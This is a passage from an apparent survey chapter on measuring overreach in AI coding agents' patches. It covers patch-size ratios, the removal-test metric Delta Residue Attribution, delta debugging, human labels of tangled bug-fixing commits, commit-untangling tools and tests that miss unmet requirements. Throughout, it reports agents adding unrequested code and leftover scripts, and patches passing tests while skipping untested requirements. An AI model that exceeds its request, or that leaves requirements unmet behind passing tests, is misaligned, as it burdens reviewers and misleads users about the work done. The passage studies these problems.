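For issues in real projects, where nobody planted the bug, researchers can compare a model's patch with the one the developers wrote. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) did this in *Refine After Generation* for 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified. For each issue a system resolved, they divided its number of added and deleted lines by the developers' number, then averaged the ratios. All 28 systems wrote larger patches than the developers on average, and the median system changed 121.78% more lines.

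Some of those lines aren't part of the fix. Coding agents often write new tests or small scripts to reproduce a bug, and leave them in the patch. Four systems exceeded the developers' patches by more than 1,000%, and in each of them over three quarters of the resolved patches contained such files. A forgotten script is overreach, but many developers would welcome a new test, and a line count doesn't distinguish between the two. Averaging ratios also exaggerates some differences. If the developers changed one line and the agent changed 11, that issue enters the average as a 1,000% excess, though the difference is only 10 lines.

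Luo and colleagues use developers' patches only as relative reference points because those patches aren't always minimal. Patches of the same size can also consist of different edits. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which compares agents' patches with developers' by files, lines and functions, notes that equal counts don't imply the same files or design. Goel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote patches of nearly the same relative size, with 0.86 and 0.84 lines per developer line. GPT-6.1 Sol's patches were slightly smaller, but a lower share of their edits was needed according to the removal test, 0.887 against 0.922 for Claude Sonnet 5.

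A patch may also be small because the model left out part of the request that no test checks. Relative size then makes an incomplete patch look restrained.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that asking for small patches helped. Systems explicitly prompted for them exceeded the developers' line counts by 208.83% on average, against 191.39% for systems with no such instruction. This seems to contradict the effect of the preservation clause, but Zhu and colleagues changed only that clause and kept the model and tasks the same, whereas Luo and colleagues' 28 systems differ in their models and working methods. Zhu and colleagues' result is therefore much better evidence of what an instruction does to a short repair. In Luo and colleagues' study, systems that repeatedly revised their patches exceeded the developers' line counts by 406.46%, compared with 95.60% for the others, and a sentence in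 the prompt may be too weak to offset that difference.

Luo and colleagues then trained a model called RECAP to shorten patches after an agent has written them. For patches from four systems, it cut the average excess over the developers' line counts from 242.14% to 4.24%. Among the patches from SWE-agent, one of the four, it broke 19 that had worked but repaired 43 that had failed, apparently because some of the extra code had been causing the failures.

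### Using edit size to train models

Researchers now also use measures of edit size to train models. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether the repair was correct. On Python tasks, the pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share of attempts that passed with no more edits than the reference fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. When they also penalized large edits, but only on problems where enough of the model's attempts succeeded, the pass rate reached 91.2% and the share that passed with no more edits than the reference reached 81.6%.

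*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pairs of buggy and fixed programs, giving extra weight to the tokens that both versions share so the model learns to copy them. Compared with standard training on such pairs, the full method raised the pass rate by up to 65.6% in relative terms and reduced the average edit distance by up to 32.6%.

Zhu and colleagues include excess distance in the training reward. A passing repair earns 0.1 minus its excess distance, and a failed repair earns −0.2. The repair with the unnecessary check for an empty list would earn 0.1 − 0.338 = −0.238, less than a failed repair. A valid alternative fix with the same excess distance would receive the same penalty, so training would discourage it too.

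The trained model still did well on types of corruption it hadn't seen, passing 78.2% of the tasks with a mean excess of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs from open-source projects. After training, the excess of their smaller model fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate stayed about the same, going from 7.4% to 7.0%. With so few successful repairs, this is only tentative evidence that the reduction in excess carries over to bugs made by programmers.

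## Removing each block to see whether it was needed: Delta Residue Attribution

The removal test can show which parts of a patch are surplus, which excess distance and patch size can't do, and it doesn't need a reference patch. Goel and colleagues built this test into a method called Delta Residue Attribution (DRA) and used it to grade thousands of agent-written patches and developers' patches for the same tasks.

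### From a patch to a score

DRA starts with a resolved task, which means the program passes all the task's tests with the agent's patch applied. It splits the patch into blocks and applies the removal test to each one, putting the block back before trying the next. A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Two runs separated by only one unchanged line count as a single block, as does a new or deleted file.

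Let S be the program with the whole patch and m the number of blocks. Let O(S − u) be 1 if the tests accept the program without block u, and 0 if they reject it. Then

n(u) = 1 − O(S − u)

necessity precision = Σ n(u) / m

where n(u) is 1 for a needed block and 0 for an unneeded one. Necessity precision is therefore ordinary precision with the block as the counting unit and the removal test as the standard of justification.

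Goel and colleagues count a block as needed if removing it leaves a program that can't run, which slightly favours whoever wrote the patch. Among more than 30,000 blocks in the SWE-bench Verified patches, 39 removals left code that didn't parse and another 22 made the tests hang repeatedly.

The formula doesn't work for patches that fail. Removing one block from a program that already fails its tests will usually leave it failing, so nearly every block would count as needed and the patch would score close to 1. The study therefore covers only resolved patches, which excludes the regressive repairs that Chai and colleagues found to be common. DRA also can't measure recall, because every patch in the sample meets all the requirements that the tests check.

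### The parse_date example

Goel and colleagues illustrate the method with an issue about a function that reads dates. The call `parse_date("")` raises an error when it should return `None`, and the task's test checks for `None`. An agent submits a patch with four blocks:

| Edit | Test without this block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | Passes | Unneeded |
| Fix the handling of an empty string | Fails | Needed |
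| Rename a local variable | Passes | Unneeded |
| Write a debugging message to the log | Passes | Unneeded |

Only one of the four blocks is needed, so necessity precision is 1/4. The score weights the three unneeded blocks equally, although their effects differ. Renaming a local variable doesn't affect the function's callers, but the type check may change what happens when a caller passes in a number.

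### Delta debugging and 1-minimality

The idea of testing a program with some of its changes left out comes from delta debugging, which Zeller (1999) introduced in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* A new release of the debugger GDB had stopped working properly with his graphical front end, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. His program tested subsets of the changes and found the one responsible within a few hours.

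Zeller later used the same approach to shorten inputs that make a program crash. In one case, it reduced 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* defines when such a result is minimal. Zeller was looking for the smallest set of changes that still causes a failure, but the definitions work equally well for the smallest set that still passes the tests.

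The strictest standard is the global minimum, where no smaller subset of the original changes would work. Finding it can require testing every subset, and a 20-block patch has more than a million. A local minimum requires only that no smaller subset of the remaining changes would work, but confirming this still means testing every one of those subsets. Zeller therefore settles for 1-minimality, which requires that no single change can be removed on its own. Checking this for a 20-block patch takes 20 test runs. A patch has a necessity precision of 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal.

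Removing one block at a time can give the wrong answer when blocks depend on each other. Suppose a patch strips stray spaces from an email address on the login page and strips them again just before the database lookup. The login still works if either block is removed, so both count as unneeded, but it fails if both are removed. Zeller calls this kind of combined effect interference. The opposite error occurs if an agent adds a helper function that nobody requested and a call to it. Removing only the function makes the call crash, so the function counts as needed, even though the program would pass with both removed.

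The first kind of error seems to be rare. Goel and colleagues took 2,717 blocks that a stricter oracle (described below) had graded as unneeded and removed all of them at once from their patches. Of the 6,724 patches in this check, 99.8% still passed. The check doesn't measure how often the second kind occurs, because it removed only blocks DRA had already graded as unneeded. DRA also counts a whole block as needed even if only one of its lines is.

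### Agents and developers under the same test

Goel and colleagues analysed 7,660 resolved trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. Eighteen models from four providers produced them, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Of the resulting patches, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. DeepSWE tasks ask for new features, and their patches have about six times as many blocks as those from SWE-bench Verified.

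On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' patches look much larger than the developers', mostly because the comparison counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines when its whole patch was compared with the developers' source code alone. When Goel and colleagues left out test files, the ratio fell to 1.09, and for blocks of code alone it was 0.86.

Agents had slightly higher necessity precision for code than developers, averaging 0.887 versus 0.864 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.797 versus 0.785 on DeepSWE. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three (Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash) scored significantly lower. On DeepSWE, no model scored significantly higher than the developers.

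The developers' mean is consistent with the earlier finding that the tests didn't need 33% of the developers' blocks, because the mean gives every patch equal weight regardless of size, and a patch with only one code block always scores 1. Pooling the blocks from all patches instead shows that roughly 26% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'.

The agents' scores can only be interpreted alongside the developers' scores because test quality varies so much. Goel and colleagues also graded two models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, where each had a necessity precision of about 0.6. The developers scored only about 0.5 on the same tasks, so tests that check too little probably explain much of the two fifths of the models' code that was counted as surplus.

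Even with this baseline, weak tests may not affect developers and agents equally. If an issue asks for two things and the tests check only one, a developer who does both loses precision, while an agent that skips the untested one does not. Undetected underreach could explain part of the agents' small lead.

### Whether unrequested tests are overreach

When Goel and colleagues included every block in the calculation, the agents' mean necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.887 to 0.472. The main reason is that 81.5% of the patches edit a test file. SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading, so removing an agent's test almost never changes the result, and the test counts as unneeded however good it is.

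A score that includes test edits mostly measures how often a model writes tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited tests in only 45 of its 367 patches and scored 0.848 over all blocks. GPT-6.1 Sol edited them in all 377 of its patches and scored 0.273. On code alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.929 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.887.

For this reason, Goel and colleagues leave test edits ungraded and report them separately. They use the term extra edits for the test edits and unneeded blocks together. The mix differs considerably between the two benchmarks:

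| Type of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

Most of the remainder consists of changes to comments and formatting.

Counting every new test as overreach is hard to defend for SWE-bench, even though bug reports seldom ask for tests. The developers added tests with their own fixes, and the benchmark uses those tests for grading. In projects that work this way, a maintainer would probably expect a test with a bug fix, so the request implicitly authorises one unless someone has said to leave the tests alone.

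The agents' tests were also fairly useful. Goel and colleagues measured this with mutation testing, which counts how many small, automatically generated bugs, or mutants, a test suite detects. They used 1,962 mutants in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' new tests detected 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' new or strengthened tests detected 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed.

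The agents rarely confirmed that a new test would have caught the original bug. Only 8.7% of the patches with test edits had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. Some tests also checked unneeded code. In patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to functions or other names found only in the unneeded code. Such tests give a reviewer more to read and can make the unneeded code look necessary, because removing it makes a test fail.

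It therefore makes sense to judge a test together with the code it checks. A test for the empty date in the `parse_date` example supports the request. If the agent had also added support for dates in Roman numerals, neither the feature nor its tests would be justified.

### Blocks that the tests don't check

To find out what the unneeded code did, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write eight behavioural probes for each block. A probe is a short piece of code that calls the changed part of the program with chosen inputs and prints the results. The researchers based the probes on an earlier tool called PatchDiff. They gave the model the issue and the effect of removing the block, but not the benchmark's tests or the developers' patch. They then ran the probes on the agent's full version, the version without the block, and the developers' version.

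The study probed 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code blocks. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases, such as by making it raise or suppress an error on some input. Removing the other 11%, which included duplicate checks, had no visible effect. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded a sample of the blocks and found a change in 81%, while GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 89% of the same sample. At either rate, a reviewer can't safely skip this code, although the probes were designed to find differences and don't measure how often a user would notice one.

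For 36% of the blocks, the developers' program behaved like the agent's full version, so the block did something that the developers had also done but not tested. For 45%, it behaved like the version without the block. These 1,586 blocks, about one for every four patches, are the best candidates for overreach in the sample. Some may still be justified, since an agent can handle an input that the issue covers but the developers overlooked.

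Goel and colleagues use these results to define a strengthened oracle, which counts a block as needed if the tests require it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch. They also tried a more lenient oracle that accepts any block that affects behaviour. The table gives the mean necessity precision for code on SWE-bench Verified under each oracle.

| What makes a block count as needed | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
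|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| The tests fail without it, or it matches the developers' behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

Strengthening the oracle turns the agents' small lead over the developers into a clear deficit. Twelve of the 18 models now score significantly below the developers, and none scores above them.

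This result reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because the strengthened oracle compares the developers' patches with themselves. If a developer's block changes behaviour, the full developers' patch has the same behaviour, so the block counts as needed. All 363 of the developers' blocks that changed behaviour passed, but only 1,263 of the agents' 3,151 did. The developers therefore score 0.970 under both of the broader oracles in the table, while requiring a match with the developers' behaviour lowers the agents' score by about five points.

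The tests alone have the opposite weakness, since they ignore most of what the developers did beyond the tested behaviour. The most lenient oracle would accept an unrequested feature as long as it did something. The study therefore doesn't establish whether agents or developers write more unjustified code, but its figures do show that agents' code contains far less surplus than the ratio of 2.33 suggests.

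### Where the unneeded code comes from

Before the main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. To test it, they replayed each agent's edits and traced every block to the step that last wrote it. They then classified the steps by purpose, using two simple rules and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The hypothesis was wrong for code. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks, or 3.9%, came from steps in which the agent was exploring the program, reproducing the bug or trying out an idea. Writing the fix produced 83%, and revising it later produced another 11%. A second model agreed with most of the classifications, but no person checked them.

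Debugging scripts and messages almost never remained in these patches, whereas Luo and colleagues found leftover test and reproduction files in most of the resolved patches from some systems. They took their patches from a public leaderboard in November 2025, so the difference may be that newer agents are better at removing such leftovers. Removing them before submission would do little about the unneeded code that Goel and colleagues found, because the agents wrote that code as part of the solution.

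### Does solving more tasks mean writing more surplus code?

Goel and colleagues compared each model's necessity precision for code with its resolve rate, the share of tasks whose tests it passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the Spearman correlation across the 18 models was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. On DeepSWE, it was −0.59 across 17 models (p = 0.01), so models that solved more tasks tended to have more of their code unneeded. The table gives the results for six of the models.

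| Model | Resolve rate, SWE-bench Verified | Code necessity | Resolve rate, DeepSWE | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.887 | 68.1% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 0.928 | 37.2% | 0.840 |

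Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

The negative correlation on DeepSWE might arise because better models solve harder tasks, which need larger patches. When Goel and colleagues compared each model only with others on the same tasks, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.52 but remained significant. Stronger models may add more unrequested features. They may also implement requested features more completely, including details the tests don't check, which DRA would also count as unneeded. Goel and colleagues didn't apply the strengthened oracle to DeepSWE, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

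Luo and colleagues found a similar link between capability and patch size on SWE-bench Verified. Patches from the 12 systems that resolved the most issues had on average 223% more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 118% more for the bottom 12. Necessity precision for code has no such relation to resolve rate on the same benchmark, so extra tests and other files may account for much of the difference in size.

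The program that runs the model seems to affect necessity precision much less than the model does. In small comparisons on the same tasks, replacing Copilot CLI with Claude Code or another agent program changed the average by less than 0.02.

### Finding and removing unneeded code

A user normally doesn't have the benchmark's tests, so Goel and colleagues looked for ways to remove unneeded code without them. They report each method's precision, the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and its recall, the share of unneeded blocks that it removed. These figures measure how well the method finds unneeded blocks, not how well the patch follows the request.

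In a self-audit, a model sees the issue and its finished patch, has to justify each block, and drops those it can't justify. If the original model was unavailable, a related one did the audit. In test-based pruning, a program removes a block whenever the tests available to the agent still pass without it, then tries the next block on the smaller patch. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, where the strengthened oracle determined which blocks were unneeded.

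| Method | Precision | Recall | Patches that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests and the project's existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

When the models audited their own code, they missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded blocks, but they could sometimes recognise their own overreach. Among blocks that the benchmark's tests didn't need, they dropped 40.5% of those whose behaviour was absent from the developers' program, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour was also in it. It is unclear why the models write such code if they can identify some of it afterwards.

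Pruning found almost twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. Most of the wrongly removed blocks did something that neither set of tests checked. Deleting them to reduce overreach causes underreach.

The survival rate of 89.1% also understates how often pruning can break a patch. The method applied to only 2,495 patches, mainly because many agents left no test command that a program could rerun. Of those, 1,468 had a single code block, which the pruning program never removes. The roughly 270 patches that stopped working must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could shorten.

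Nearly all the unneeded code was already there when all the agent's own tests first passed, so stopping the agent at that point would have made little difference. For patches that the agent continued to edit, Goel and colleagues compared the version from that point with the final patch. Necessity precision was 0.710 for the earlier version and 0.700 for the final one.

Another way to reduce surplus code is to shorten the agent's trajectory rather than its patch. *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* (2026) does this with TRIM, which removed 17.9% to 32.9% of functionally unnecessary edits with little loss of performance and needed about half as much testing as delta debugging. Pruning removed a larger share of the unneeded code in Goel and colleagues' study, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because the two studies define surplus edits differently.

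With good tests, a safer option is to keep the original patch whenever the shorter one fails. Luo and colleagues tried this with RECAP, their model for shortening patches. Every issue that an agent had resolved stayed resolved, but the average excess over the developers' line counts fell only to 18.55%, compared with 4.24% when they accepted every shortened patch. This safeguard depended on the benchmark's tests, and a user who has just reported a new bug is unlikely to have equivalent ones.

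### Comparing the results with human judgement

Goel and colleagues checked whether the blocks that DRA graded as unneeded were in places that the developers had left alone. About 18% of the agents' code blocks were outside every function that the developers changed, compared with 43% of the unneeded blocks. DRA was also much better than block size at predicting which blocks were outside those functions. The rest of the unneeded blocks were inside functions that the developers changed, where location is weak evidence of whether an edit was justified.

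Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required, over-editing or unsure. Two language models have labelled them and agreed on 72. No person has labelled the blocks, so the study can't show how often a reviewer would want to remove code that DRA classifies as unneeded.

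## Asking people which changed lines belong to a bug fix

In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had people label the purpose of each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves to a project's history in one step. The share of changed lines that people judge to be part of the fix is a precision score for the developers' changes.

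### Tangled commits

A tangled commit addresses more than one concern. *FixMiner* (Koyuncu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from GWT, a toolkit for building web applications. Some browsers failed on pages served with a certain content type, and a developer fixed this by making the program show a warning when it encounters that type. The same commit corrects the typo "an an application" in an unrelated message. Three of the commit's four hunks belong to the fix, so its precision, counted in hunks, is 3/4.

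The term "tangled changes" comes from *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013). Herzig and Zeller thought tangling did little harm to development itself, but they worried about its effect on research on bugs. Researchers often assume that every file in a bug-fixing commit had a bug, so if a developer commits a fix together with a new feature, the feature's files count as faulty too. Herzig and Zeller estimated that this caused at least 16.6% of source files in five open-source Java projects to be wrongly linked to bug reports.

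Herzig and Zeller also classified more than 7,000 commits by hand and reported that up to 15% of bug fixes were tangled. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* (2016), an extended version of the study, gives a range of 7% to 20%. Both figures are uncertain because Herzig and Zeller classified a commit only when they had no doubt. According to Herbold and colleagues, they judged 298 of 3,047 bug-fixing commits to be tangled and 251 not to be, and left the other 2,498 undecided. The true share could therefore be anywhere from about 10% to 92%.

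### Four labels for every line

Herbold and colleagues took their commits from open-source Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. The commits fixed 2,328 bugs and changed 289,904 lines. Anyone with a computing degree or a year of Java experience could take part, and 64 people labelled data.

Four people labelled each commit independently. They gave every changed line one of six labels:

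- part of the bug fix
- whitespace only
- documentation
- refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does
- tests
- an improvement unrelated to the bug

A line has a consensus label if at least three of the four people chose the same one. Participants could become co-authors if they labelled at least 200 commits and agreed with the consensus on at least 70% of their lines. This rule gave them a reason to label carefully, but also to pick the label they expected others to pick.

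The labelling software filled in some labels beforehand, which may have raised agreement on easy lines such as comments. But participants didn't always accept its labels. Of the 23,682 lines it marked as refactoring, 21.6% ended up with a consensus label of bug fix.

### How much of a bug-fixing commit fixes the bug

The table shows how the changed lines divide up. Production code here means Java files other than tests and examples.

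| Label | All files | Production code |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No consensus, at least one vote for bug fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| No consensus, no vote for bug fix | 6.0% | 3.1% |

Judging the developers by a precision of 25% would be harsh, because the bug-fix label covers only lines that correct the faulty logic. Herbold and colleagues regard adding tests with a fix as good practice. If tests and documentation also count as justified, the same commits have a precision of 79%.

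Refactorings and unrelated improvements are better candidates for overreach. Together they make up only 2.3% of all changed lines and 4.3% of those in production code, but more of them may be among the lines without consensus. Herbold and colleagues estimate that 12% to 35% of the bugs have fixes tangled with such changes in production code. The range is wide mainly because the lines without consensus may or may not be such changes.

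In the median commit, 75.0% of the changed production lines belong to the fix, compared with 49.2% for all commits pooled. A few large commits with little fixing lower the pooled figure. The paper's main text gives the average share as 22% to 38% for all files and 69% to 93% for production code, but the abstract gives 17% to 32% and 66% to 87%. The 38% upper limit also mixes two kinds of average, because it adds the pooled share of disputed lines to a figure for the median commit. The line counts are a safer basis for comparison.

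Studies using other methods have also found many unneeded changes in developers' fixes. Herzig and Zeller describe a study by Dallmeier, who reduced fixes from two open-source projects to the changes that made the regression tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were responsible for the fix. In their removal test, Goel and colleagues found that a third of the developers' blocks were unneeded.

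This is a problem for any score that uses a developer's commit as its reference patch. If the commit includes a refactoring that nobody asked for, an agent that makes the same refactoring gets credit for it, and an agent that makes only the fix is scored as incomplete.

### Where the labellers disagreed

Herbold and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. They found a kappa of 0.67, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. That figure covers all the lines, including many in test files that were easy to label. In production code, 14.3% of the lines had at least one vote for bug fix but no consensus label.

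Some of this could be carelessness. To estimate how much, Herbold and colleagues looked at lines where three people agreed and the fourth chose something else, and treated the odd vote as a slip. This gives an error rate of 9.0% per label in production code. If p is that rate, the chance that exactly two of four labellers slip on the same line is

6 × p² × (1 − p)² = 6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04

So slips would leave about 4% of production lines without consensus, far fewer than the labellers disputed. Most of the disagreement was about whether a line belonged to the fix or was a refactoring or unrelated improvement, and precision depends on that distinction.

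In some cases, the line itself is ambiguous. Suppose a program crashes at the line `a.foo();` when `a` has no value, and a developer adds a check around it:

```
if (a != null) {
    a.foo();
}
```

The diff lists `a.foo();` as changed because it is now indented. One labeller may call it part of the fix and another a whitespace change. In the cases that Herbold and colleagues found, most participants labelled every line of such a fix as part of it. If the developer had instead added an early return above `a.foo();` for when `a` has no value, the diff would not list `a.foo();` as changed.

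The 14.3% somewhat overstates the disagreement about scope, because consensus requires agreement on a specific label, while precision depends only on whether a line belongs to the bug fix. A line with two votes for documentation, one for unrelated improvement and one for bug fix has no consensus label, even though three of the four people placed it outside the fix. In Herbold and colleagues' breakdown, 12,837 of the 20,722 disputed production lines (8.9% of all production lines) had two votes for bug fix and two against. On the remaining disputed lines (5.4% of all production lines), three of the four people voted against bug fix.

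### What disputed lines do to a precision score

Suppose a change has E edited lines. The labellers agree that J of them are justified and dispute another D. Precision then lies between

J / E, if none of the disputed lines is justified, and

(J + D) / E, if all of them are.

The width of this range is D / E, the share of disputed lines. For the developers' production code, precision is between 49% and 64%, or between 49% and 58% if only the evenly split lines count as disputed.

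The effect on a comparison can be larger. Take two agents that each edit 200 lines, with 14% of the lines disputed:

| | Agreed justified | Agreed unjustified | Disputed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 130 | 42 | 28 | 65% to 79% |
| Agent B | 142 | 30 | 28 | 71% to 85% |

Agent B leads by six points if the disputed lines all count the same way. But if A's disputed lines are justified and B's are not, A leads by 79% to 71%. Agent B would need a lead of more than 14 points to stay ahead however the disputes were settled, or more than nine points if 9% of lines were disputed.

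This is the worst case. Two agents working on the same tasks probably produce similar kinds of disputed lines, so a fixed rule, such as counting every refactoring as unjustified, would preserve most of the gap between them. Disagreement therefore matters more for absolute scores and small differences than for large differences. Disputes at this rate could not reverse the 32-point gap between two models in the Precise Debugging Benchmark, but they could reverse the agents' 2.3-point lead over developers in Goel and colleagues' study if people rather than tests judged the edits.

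The dispute rate will vary with the task. People should agree more easily about a planted one-line bug than about a fix spread over several files. The participants were also mostly outsiders to the projects and never discussed their disagreements, so maintainers who talked the cases over might settle many of the disputes. Adding labellers would mainly remove slips. A study with a single annotator, like Zhu, Lim and Kan's audit of large repairs, can't detect slips or disputes.

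### Separating tangled changes automatically

A program that split each commit by purpose would let a reviewer judge a few groups of edits instead of hundreds of lines. Herzig and Zeller built an early one, but to score it, they needed tangled commits, which mix several purposes, whose correct division was known. As outsiders, they didn't trust themselves to divide real ones correctly. Instead, they merged commits they had already classified as single-purpose, choosing ones a developer might plausibly have combined, such as consecutive commits by the same person.

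Herzig and Zeller score the program by the share of edits it puts in the right group. If it misplaces two of nine edits, it scores 7/9. They call this precision, but it measures how well the program sorts edits, not whether any of them was justified.

Recent systems use language models but are still tested on merged commits. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first groups changed statements that depend on each other. A language model describes the likely purpose of each group, and the system combines groups with similar purposes. The model then reviews each combined group and removes edits that don't fit, for up to three rounds. With GPT-4o, this costs about five cents per commit.

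The C# data set contains 1,612 artificial commits, each made from two or three real ones. Zhu, Tian and colleagues tested the systems on the most recent 10% of each project's commits. The table gives two accuracy scores each for Atomizer, for a rule-based method by Herzig and colleagues, and for HD-GNN, the best earlier method in the comparison.

| Method | Changed statements only | All statements |
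|---|---|---|
| Herzig and colleagues | 28.3% | 62.4% |
| HD-GNN | 50.5% | 90.6% |
| Atomizer | 57.0% | 96.7% |

The score on all statements is higher than the score on changed statements because it includes unchanged code, which a method gets right by leaving it alone. Zhu, Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a file of 100 statements, five of them changed. A system that places three of the five correctly scores 60% on changed statements and 98% on all statements. The score on changed statements is the useful one here because, like precision and recall, it ignores true negatives.

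Even 57.0% is less impressive than it sounds, because under Herzig and Zeller's way of matching groups, a program that left a two-part commit in one piece would place at least half of the commit's edits correctly. Atomizer scored slightly higher on a small set of real commits annotated by expert developers, with 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java. It therefore misplaced more than a third of the changed statements, which is too many for it to replace human labellers when calculating precision.

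*LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports improvements of 44% for C# and 82% for Java over the best earlier method it tested. These appear to be relative gains, so they aren't comparable with Atomizer's lead of 6.5 percentage points over HD-GNN.

The artificial commits are also reliable test cases only if the original commits were clean. Zhu, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that some may be slightly tangled, and Herbold and colleagues' data suggest that such tangling is common. If a developer had committed a refactoring and a fix together, a program that correctly separated them would get a lower score.

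Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, make the related point that the developers' grouping isn't the only reasonable one, and they evaluate untangling by its practical results instead. Their system, RucTangle, divides a patch into an ordered series of commits and checks after each one that the project's tests still load. If they don't, it reorders, regroups or merges the commits. On 131 patches written by Claude Opus 4.6, every RucTangle series passed this check after every commit, with a median of eight commits per patch. For four other methods, including a version of Atomizer, between 20.6% and 37.4% of the series failed at least one check.

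Jiang and colleagues then gave agents 453 patches that had broken existing features and asked them to repair the damage. When RucTangle split each patch into commits, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8% to 36.0% for Nemotron. Four of the six models improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. RucTangle also flagged the commit that had probably caused the failure, so the split may account for only part of the gain. The other two untangling methods tested didn't do this, and their gains were at most 1.9 percentage points.

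None of these systems determines whether a group of edits was justified. In the artificial commits, every group is a task that a developer completed on purpose, so these commits contain no overreach. An untangling program might put an agent's unrequested refactoring in a separate commit, which would make it easier to notice and undo, but someone would still have to compare that commit with the request.

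## Patches that pass the tests and leave requirements unmet

Most studies of overreach score only patches that pass their tests, and so assume that those patches did everything the request required. In other words, they take recall to be 1. This is correct only if every requirement has a test that would catch any failure to meet it. If a request contains R requirements and thorough tests cover only T of them, a pass shows that

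T / R ≤ recall ≤ 1

In the earlier request about stray spaces and failed logins, a change that never writes to the log can pass with a recall of 1/2 if no test reads the log. A test may also check only one example of a general rule. If the only test address ends with a space, a change that removes trailing spaces but not leading ones will pass. Other requirements appear in neither the request nor the tests, such as keeping passwords out of the log, which every maintainer would want but few people would think to ask for.

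### Searching for differences that the tests miss

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from three systems, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which resolved between 53.0% and 62.2% of the 500 issues.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' other test files too, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' own patch passed. One of these patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format, and the new encoding apparently no longer matched Django's existing decoder for that format.

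The developers' tests have gaps of their own, so Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, the tool on which Goel and colleagues later modelled their behavioural probes. PatchDiff looks for a differentiating test, which passes with one of two patches and fails with the other. It compares each system's patch with the developers' patch in four steps:

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call directly on the way to the code that either patch changed. Developers usually have definite expectations about such functions. PatchDiff keeps up to ten of them, preferring those closest to the changed code.
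2. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code. The model compares the patches and writes ten candidate test files.
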